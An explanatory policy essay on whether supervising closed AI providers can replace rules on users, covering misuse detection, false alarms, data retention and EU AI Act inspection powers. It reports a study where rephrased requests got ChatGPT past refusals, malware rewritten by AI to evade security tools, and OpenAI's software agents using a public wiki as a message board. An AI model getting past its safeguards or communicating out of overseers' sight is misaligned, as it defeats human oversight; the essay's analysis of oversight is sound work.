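# Government oversight of closed AI providers as a substitute for controlling how models are used

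## What does overseeing the provider replace?

Under government oversight of closed AI providers, the state supervises the companies that run AI models and relies on those companies to deal with users. A closed provider keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their strongest models. Every request passes through those servers, so the company has a chance to notice someone using the model for fraud or a cyberattack and to stop serving that person. A government that wants to reduce such misuse can make rules for the company, inspect it and fine it, or it can make rules for users, deciding who may have access to a model and for what purposes.

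The European Union's AI Act leans towards supervising providers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act's most specific and demanding duties against misuse fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. Whether such duties can replace rules on users depends a good deal on what each party in the chain from model to harm knows.

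### Four parties and one fraud

Suppose a small software company sells an app that drafts business letters. The company has no model of its own, so the app sends each subscriber's text to a provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's model and receive answers. One subscriber uses the app to prepare an invoice fraud. He asks for emails that pose as a building supplier and tell the supplier's clients to send their payments to a new bank account.

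The regulator is at the top of this chain, followed by the closed provider. The app company is a downstream customer, a business that builds a product on a provider's model and serves its own end users. The fraudster is the end user, and his fraud is downstream misuse because it happens after the provider has supplied access.

The provider may see the text of the requests, but they arrive under the app company's account, mixed in with thousands of requests for honest letters. The app company has the subscriber's name and card number, but may know very little about how the model behaves. Only the fraudster knows what the emails are for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in general terms: developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not the uses, while users know the uses but not the failure modes. It concludes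 that placing every duty on one party makes that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control. The users it discusses are mostly regulated firms, such as banks, that want to comply but lack information. A fraudster also knows how the model is being used, but has a reason to hide it.

More information about the model would not show whether the request is fraudulent either, because a supplier that really has changed banks needs the same letter the fraudster asked for. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) makes the general point that the provider may be the best judge of a model's danger in the abstract and still be badly placed to judge a particular act in context.

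All of this assumes that the model stays on the provider's servers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. If the app company had built its product on an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, the regulator would have no provider to supervise.

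### Direct control, and the case for going through the provider

Direct control over use means government rules that apply to users, uses or access. In the letter-writing example, a government could require every subscriber to prove their identity before using a model, forbid people to generate payment requests with AI, or block the model in its territory. Such rules would add to fraud law, which applies whatever tools the fraudster uses. Provider oversight might replace these added rules, but nobody proposes that it replace fraud law.

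Both governments and AI providers have restricted the use of facial recognition. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, noted that some governments had banned their public sector from using it; San Francisco did so in 2019. Around the same time, Microsoft denied police access to its facial recognition technology, and Google chose not to sell facial recognition as a service. San Francisco's ban controlled use directly and applied to city agencies whichever vendor they used. The companies' refusals were voluntary, and each covered only that company's product. Under provider oversight, a regulator would check that companies make such refusals and perhaps require them to.

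It makes sense to start with the companies that build the underlying models, because they are few and generally well-resourced. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) finds that the developers who modify someone else's model are so numerous and varied, from individuals to large corporations across the world, that a single set of rules is unlikely to suit them. End users far outnumber both groups.

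The provider also keeps records of use and controls the model. Javadi and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged for their AI services by use, so each already kept some record of who sent what and when. A provider can close an account, change how its model responds, or withdraw the model, none of which the police can do by themselves, even after identifying a fraudster.

Privacy is a further argument, though I think a weaker one than it first appears.

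The state does not need to read users' conversations if the company monitors them and the regulator inspects the company. But someone still has to monitor them, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a model's training does not.

Supporters of rules for providers also worry about who would bear responsibility without them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues in a model bill on product liability that only the leading developers control the design choices and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe, and that they use contracts to shift liability to downstream businesses. In modelling described in Fast Company Middle East, a weak safety rule aimed only at downstream applications can lead the large provider to reduce its own effort, making the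 final product less safe. Well-calibrated rules on both companies did better in some of the settings modelled, which is stronger support for regulating both than for regulating only the provider.

Williams and colleagues see drawbacks in relying on the provider. It cannot foresee everything its customers will do, and it may protect itself by forbidding too much. If its precautions fail, a regulator with no power over how the models are used may be unable to step in.

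### From gatekeepers to computing providers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of a wrong but might have prevented it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He defined gatekeeper liability as the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An AI provider fits this description, at least while the wrongdoer needs its model.

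Kraakman did not want to conscript everyone in that position. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out his four tests:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
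- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, who in this case are honest suppliers whose letters an overcautious provider refuses to write. Invoice fraud plausibly meets the test's deterrence condition, since penalties may not reach a fraudster who is abroad and using a false name. The reliability condition is harder to meet, because a fraudster whom one provider turns away can try another or download an open-weight model.

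He distinguished several ways of doing the job. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail simple criteria, and a chaperone watches and influences a client through a long relationship. A provider can act as a bouncer with a know-your-customer check, which verifies a customer's identity. Catching the invoice fraud requires something closer to a chaperone, but the provider's relationship is with the app company, which has done nothing wrong.

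In Kraakman's account, gatekeeper liability usually supplemented direct efforts to deter the wrongdoer. When it replaces those efforts, the gatekeeper has to do more. Zittrain's history of the internet, in which direct enforcement had a poor record, shows why a substitute is attractive. The No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 let American prosecutors charge people who wilfully shared copyrighted works online, even without seeking a profit. Without a matching investment in enforcement, the law did not bring infringement back down to its level before computer networks.

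The same history suggests that liability rules can discourage monitoring. In 1991 a federal court cleared the online service CompuServe in a defamation case because it regarded the company as a passive conduit. Four years later a New York court held a rival, Prodigy, to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress superseded the Prodigy ruling in 1996, but Javadi and colleagues saw a similar problem for AI providers in EU law as it stood in 2020. The law protected hosting companies that had no actual knowledge of illegal activity. It was uncertain whether AI providers qualified for that protection. If they did, they could lose it by monitoring, so they might prefer to "play dumb".

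Data protection law added a second difficulty. A provider that wanted to examine sensitive personal data for signs of misuse would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned, but it could not identify them without examining the data. Javadi and colleagues suggested that a law expressly requiring monitoring might resolve this.

In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) proposes that AI developers let people interact with their models at arm's length instead of giving out copies. The developer restricts what users may do and prevents them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. An API lets the developer do both. The developer can also monitor use, cut off a user, or revoke a capability it regrets offering, whereas a developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies. Shevlane also addresses the objection that structured access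 centralises power in the developer. Writing about companies in general, Van Loo argues in *The New Gatekeepers* that using firms as enforcers is a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

Similar proposals apply one step further up the supply chain, to the companies that rent out the computing power developers use to train and run models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make these companies verify their largest AI customers, keep records and report high-risk customers, much as banks do. Their argument for control through the cloud resembles Shevlane's for the API: a computing provider can shut off remote access at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip.

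*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded the job of computing providers to four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Providers would protect models and infrastructure from theft and attack, log how much computing power each customer uses, check identities and some activities, and restrict customers who break the rules. The paper cites precedents including airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding, and banks, which must act against illicit flows of money.

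These proposals only partly apply to closed AI providers. Egan and Heim addressed how models are developed and did not cover large-scale deployment. Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a computing provider, though they thought the same four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate such services. They also offered their scheme as a complement to rules on AI developers. Ansari argues that customer checks and record keeping can in principle extend to serving models, but sees a practical difference. Customers who train models are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas an API handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

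Detecting misuse also requires different information from detecting large training runs. Heim and colleagues could promise a fair amount of privacy because non-confidential data can show whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the job takes. A fraudulent letter doesn't differ from an honest one in size or price, so someone generally needs the text, or information from outside the exchange, to find it.

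Governments have taken up the computing proposals unevenly. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers. The Commerce Department then proposed a rule requiring customer identification programmes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes, but the order is no longer in force. A different American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This rule restricts access to computing power according to who the customer is and does not require model providers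 to look for fraud.

### Three conditions

Overseeing the provider can replace direct control over use only if the provider can detect misuse and acts on it, and the regulator can tell whether the provider acted.

To detect the invoice fraud, the provider has to recognise it among the app company's ordinary traffic, perhaps with help from the app company, which knows the subscriber. If the provider keeps no usable record, or if each request looks innocent on its own, a duty to stop fraud does little to help the provider detect it.

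To stop misuse, the provider may have to press a paying customer to remove a subscriber, or cut off the whole app and every honest business that relies on it. Protecting its reputation gives it some reason to act, but it may wait because acting could reduce its revenue. Under Kraakman's tests, a gatekeeper must be able to detect misconduct and must reliably prevent it.

The regulator's own knowledge matters more once the state stops monitoring users. Heim and colleagues note that governments often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. If a provider reports no invoice fraud for a year, it may be that nobody attempted any, that the provider's checks missed it, or that staff saw it and left a valuable account open. The regulator cannot tell which from the report alone, so it needs some way to examine the provider's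 records or test its checks.

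## How does a provider detect and stop misuse?

Providers check for misuse at several points, starting when a customer opens an account, and can ban customers who break the rules. These rules are mostly the provider's own usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. The earliest checks are of little use against the invoice fraud because the account belongs to the honest app company.

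### Opening an account

AI companies usually let customers sign up online and start sending requests without speaking to anyone at the provider. Javadi and colleagues point out that a provider could vet each application first, or make customers specify what they intend to build. The provider could then compare later traffic with that specification, but vetting takes staff time and delays every honest customer.

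Know-your-customer checks require less. Anthropic has been introducing identity verification for its Claude models since April 2026. According to its help page, saved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities. From July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), personal account holders may also have to send a photo ID and a selfie if Anthropic suspects abuse or thinks they are under age. The change does not apply to corporate or API customers, so a fraudster who subscribes to a letter-writing app built on Claude would not have to identify himself to Anthropic.

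Identity checks also fail when a criminal takes over a real customer's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group that stole a company's API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. The group used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic would have found nothing wrong no matter how carefully it had checked the key's rightful owner.

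### Access according to identity

A provider can use a customer's identity to decide how much a model will do for that customer. Anthropic does this with its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Covered Models* page lists from 9 November 2026. Fable is generally available through Anthropic's own products and three large cloud companies, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

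Knowing who is asking helps a provider handle requests whose wording does not reveal their purpose. A security team looking for a flaw in its own software may send the same request as an attacker looking for a way in, and a provider that can tell them apart can help one and refuse the other. Anthropic applies this idea to individual kinds of work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the company's Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend computer systems continue with higher-risk tasks that attackers also carry out.

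This leads to refusals for users outside the approved group. Fable's first version could also give users a weaker response without telling them. After a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The notice is fairer to honest users, but it also shows an attacker which wording to change. A revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards, linked from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, substantially reduced false alarms.

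Access tiers suit dangerous work that few people need to do. They would not stop the invoice fraud, because no provider will limit help with writing business letters to approved partners.

### Checking requests and answers

Once a customer has access, the provider checks traffic with classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether text or an image breaks a rule. A classifier can check the request before the model answers, or the answer before the user receives it. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models have classifiers that block certain requests as they arrive, such as requests for help developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

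Detection is easiest when the provider knows what to look for. Companies compare uploaded images with a list of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known child sexual abuse images. Anthropic (2026) attributes 12,614 of its child-safety reports for January to June 2026 to such matches. Another 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect images not yet on a list. No similar list could exist for fraudulent letters, because the model writes each one anew.

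The model itself may also refuse, because its developer has trained it to decline harmful requests, but it does not do so reliably. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and obtained substantive guidance on 33 of 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, and on 40 of another 55 worded to get round refusals. Some answers opened with a refusal and then gave the instructions. The results show that a user may not need any special trick to get help. They do not show how often ChatGPT helps people who mean harm, because Hussain did not choose the requests to be representative and some of them could have come from an engineer with a legitimate job.

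### Records and patterns

The fraudulent letter looks innocent on its own, so the provider needs records to connect it with something else. Javadi and colleagues list the kinds of information a provider could use. The right-hand column applies their list to the letter-writing app.

| Record | Contents | In the invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Request metadata | Time, internet address, size, computing power used | When the app sent the request, probably from the app company's own server |
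| Request | The text, image or audio sent | The instruction to write the letter |
| Response | What the model returned | The finished letter |
| Processing by-products | Data created while serving the request, such as a numerical description of a face | Any score a classifier gave the letter |
| Derived data | Summaries and profiles built from the other records | The app's usual volume and mix of letters |

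A provider can use such records to calculate misuse indicators, which are measurable signs that a customer deserves a closer look. Javadi and colleagues developed indicators for facial recognition. A high rate of requests, many faces in one picture or a large number of different faces over time could mean the customer is watching a population. Repeated searches for one face could mean the customer is tracking a person, and faces together with placards could mean it is screening a protest. The provider can read the request rate from its billing data, but counting different faces may require it to record and analyse the images themselves, which is more intrusive and legally more difficult.

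None of these signs proves misuse, since a stadium counting its visitors would trigger several of them. They also cover only misuse that someone has foreseen. To catch other misuse, Javadi and colleagues suggest anomaly detection, in which software compares a customer's behaviour with its own past behaviour or with that of other customers. The second comparison assumes that most customers behave properly. Neither comparison would help much against a fraudster who requests five letters from an app that writes thousands a day.

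Reviewing requests together helps more when the misuse is large-scale or comes in stages. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gave the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question alone could come from a student. Anthropic gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work.

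The pattern may also span multiple accounts. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to copy the abilities of ChatGPT's model, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). A provider that judged each account separately could easily have mistaken many of them for busy customers.

Investigators are still learning which patterns matter. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of hacking techniques an account used was only weakly related to the rest of its score. One espionage campaign used 30 techniques and scored the maximum, while several low-risk accounts used more. The strongest marker of high risk was asking Claude for help moving between machines inside a network the attacker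 had already entered. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group.

This ranks attackers against one another. The study covered only accounts of people Anthropic had already banned, so it does not show how often an honest security tester would have the same marker.

### False alarms

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious accounts and only 0.1% of the innocent ones.

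- Malicious accounts flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Innocent accounts flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 flagged accounts are innocent, even though the detector rarely misjudges an account. There are so many innocent accounts that even a tiny error rate produces many false flags.

Someone then has to review the list. Assuming each flag takes half an hour, the review takes about 5,000 hours, or three years of one person's work. If the provider runs the detector every month and gets a similar list each time, it needs about 36 full-time reviewers to find at most 95 malicious accounts a month. It could instead ban everyone on the list, but that would cut off 10,000 innocent customers.

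For half its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 105,000, roughly a hundredfold improvement. Adding a second test is more practical. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 90 malicious accounts and 10 innocent ones remain flagged. But the mistakes are often related. A supplier that really has changed banks, for example, looks suspicious on both tests for the same reason.

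The result also depends on how common the misuse is. With 10,000 malicious accounts instead of 100, nearly half the flags would be correct. Automated bans are therefore easier to justify for common abuse, such as spam, than for a rare attempt to build a weapon. Restricting access also reduces the number of wrongful flags, because the same detector would wrongly flag about one of 1,000 approved organisations.

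Large business customers send so many requests that some will probably be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, and the mistakes are independent, a legitimate app that sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that suspended accounts at the first flag would soon lose most of its business customers.

### Review and response

Besides the leads that software produces, providers get reports from users about other users, as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes, and tips from other companies. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators then review what the person was doing and how, and try to work out who is behind it. To identify who ordered the invoice letter, they would need the app company to look up the subscriber.

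The mildest responses are to refuse a single request or pass it to a weaker model. The provider can also limit how much a customer may do. Javadi and colleagues found that Microsoft capped the rate of requests to its face service and that Amazon limited detection to 100 faces per image. Such caps slow mass surveillance without anyone having to decide whether a customer is misusing the service, though a determined customer can spread the work over several accounts.

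For more serious or repeated violations, Anthropic may warn a user, suspend the account or close it. In the invoice fraud case, the provider would do better to ask the app company to remove the fraudster than to close the company's account. OpenAI already requires customers whose conversations it agrees not to log to make sure that their own users follow its policies.

Attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so warnings between companies matter. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a fraud case from July 2026 in which a network, very likely based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for investment, romance and gambling scams and to pose as the police. The first lead came from the messaging service WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and sent identifying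 details to other companies and the authorities.

### What the misuse reports count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the previous six months. Both numbers include accounts that broke the company's commercial terms or came from countries it does not serve, so they don't measure how many users were dangerous.

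Appeals provide limited evidence of how often Anthropic bans users by mistake. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that Anthropic granted rose from 3% (1,700 of 52,000) to nearly 11% (42,000 of 398,000). Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more people, or more willing to reverse bans. The error rate for all bans remains unknown, because people banned by mistake may not appeal and people who broke the rules may appeal anyway.

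The detailed reports count much less activity. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough information to classify the techniques. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse, and the company describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. OpenAI tends to count operations. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two clusters of accounts, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported bans on two more campaigns in October. One campaign can involve a handful of accounts or 15,000, so adding the companies' totals together would be meaningless.

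None of these numbers is a detection rate, the share of all cases that were caught. A provider that catches 100 fraudsters has done very well if there were 105 and badly if there were 10,000, but it doesn't know how many there were. A rise in the number caught may mean more misuse or better detection. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may partly explain why the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within their year of data.

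Anthropic's September report includes no cases of misuse of Fable or Mythos apart from one attempt to copy a model. The models' safeguards may have deterred or stopped attackers, but some misuse may have gone undetected, and Fable had been on general sale only since June.

The cases contain some evidence of delay. OpenAI began its scam investigation after a tip from outside. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group that had targeted more than 20 organisations and bulk-exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The group's software agents used AI to rewrite its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic cut the group off, but too late for some of the victims. Estimating how much misuse a provider misses altogether requires sending it a known number of test cases, which is a job for auditors.

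### Keeping the evidence

To find a pattern of misuse that spans several weeks, a provider needs data from those weeks. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these may include requests, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store their requests and answers once it has responded. Automated checks still examine each exchange as it happens, but nobody can review the text later.

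Many businesses have good reasons to want this. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain staff may see. A provider's promise to read little of this material may not satisfy the rules these firms work under.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that the risk outweighed the objection, at least for its strongest models, and required customers of Fable and Mythos to accept 30-day data retention. Anthropic's staff cannot read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Axios quoted Anthropic's warning that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

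OpenAI did not follow. In August it previewed a way to keep zero data retention, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic changed course within weeks, announcing a system that leaves the data with the customer and offering eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pressure from business customers. Companies evidently find it hard to maintain a voluntary safeguard when a rival sells the same service without it.

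The arrangements differ in what they leave for a later investigation:

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can read a flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere at OpenAI, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Nobody at OpenAI, with the same exception |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI learns the type and severity of the risk |
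| Anthropic's Fable 5.2, by default | Stored for at least 30 days, longer during a safety investigation | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff |

The two newer systems improve on plain zero retention because software can look for patterns over time while the provider's employees see none of the text. When OpenAI announced its version, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet verify this central claim. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, but it describes the system's design and does not show how many attacks the system finds.

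They also change who has to act. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags go directly to the customer, who handles them from there. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, which presumably includes false alarms. This works well if a thief has stolen a bank's API key, since the bank wants to know and can check. It works less well if the customer is careless or is the wrongdoer. OpenAI's version leaves more control with the provider, which can use the risk signal to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic has also not explained in its announcement whether its software can compare data between customers, although it argues there that detection requires comparison across accounts.

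An authority that investigates after the misuse depends on the records the provider still has. A US agency can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, according to Anthropic's report on government requests, but the request can't recover data the company has already deleted. If the supplier's client takes two months to notice that it paid a stranger, a log kept for 30 days will no longer contain the fraudulent letter unless someone flagged it before it was deleted.

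## What can regulators inspect in the European Union, Britain and South Korea?

A regulator needs to see a provider's documents, its records of use or the model itself to find out whether the provider detects and stops misuse. The European Commission has had the power to demand documents and access to models since 2 August 2026. South Korea's government can investigate an AI company it suspects of breaking the law, while Britain's government tests models only when the companies agree.

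### Which providers the AI Act covers

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. This scope is set by Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act as amended in July. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.

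In the invoice fraud, these rules apply to the closed provider but not to the app company, which only sends requests through an API. Under the guidelines, the company would itself become a model provider if it modified the model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

Stricter rules apply to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has a large number of business users. The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts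 who advise the Commission, can prompt it to do so.

### What the Act requires on misuse

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-weight models. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, covering the model's design, training, test results and usage policy. It must also give downstream customers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The other duties concern copyright and training data. A provider could meet all these duties without checking how its customers use the model.

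Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- Test the model by state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from the model's use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The duty to reduce systemic risks covers downstream misuse, but only when the possible harm is very large. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market or society, and can spread at scale. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The harm from one subscriber's fake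 invoices is far too small to qualify. A provider that never catches small frauds may therefore still comply with Article 55, and the Commission would have little reason to inspect how the provider looks for them.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies must show that they comply with the Act, either by following the Code or in some other way. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out, but most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

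Signatories with systemic-risk models write a safety framework for the company and a report on each model, and send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To prevent misuse, the Code suggests measures such as filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Each company chooses among these measures according to the risk, so the Code does not require every provider to run the checks that Anthropic and OpenAI run. Signatories must also protect the model's weights from outsiders and insiders, and keep gathering information about the model after release.

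The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report on an incident:

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

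The reporting deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved in an incident. A provider that monitors little will find few incidents to report, so these deadlines work best for companies that already monitor well.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company reported on time. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its own software agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the matter for weeks. No customer had misused the model, but the same reporting duty would apply if one had.

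### From documents to the model

The AI Office held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers for a year before its enforcement powers began. It still prefers to start with these talks, but it can use its formal powers if they do not settle the matter.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Its request must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

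Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

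The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August, settles much of what a provider has to open up under "other technical means". Access can extend to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and tools to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. This allows white-box testing, in which evaluators examine a model's internal workings, as well as black-box testing, in which they see only its inputs and outputs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It must state in a formal decision what it wants and by when, and the access must fit the purpose of the evaluation.

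The rules also deal with ways a provider might spoil a test without openly refusing it. The Commission can set minimum speeds and capacities, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous twelve months, and the provider can object to an expert it thinks is not independent.

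Under Articles 91 and 92, officials must rely on the provider to hand over material because they cannot search its offices. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request alone, so a provider with excellent safeguards could still be fined for withholding its documents. A refusal may first lead to a second request, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes, and the company could be fined if it ignores that one too.

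Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also ask to see the evidence in the file. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Her statement supports the 24 August date and rules out later ones, including the 1 September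 date given in press coverage such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. A separate set of questions, about safety and security, went to a group that included some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen would not name them. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

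On safety, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen added in October that the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

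The question about monitoring matters most for provider oversight, but a company can give a good description of poor monitoring. To find out how well the monitoring works, the AI Office would have to follow up by requesting records or testing the system itself.

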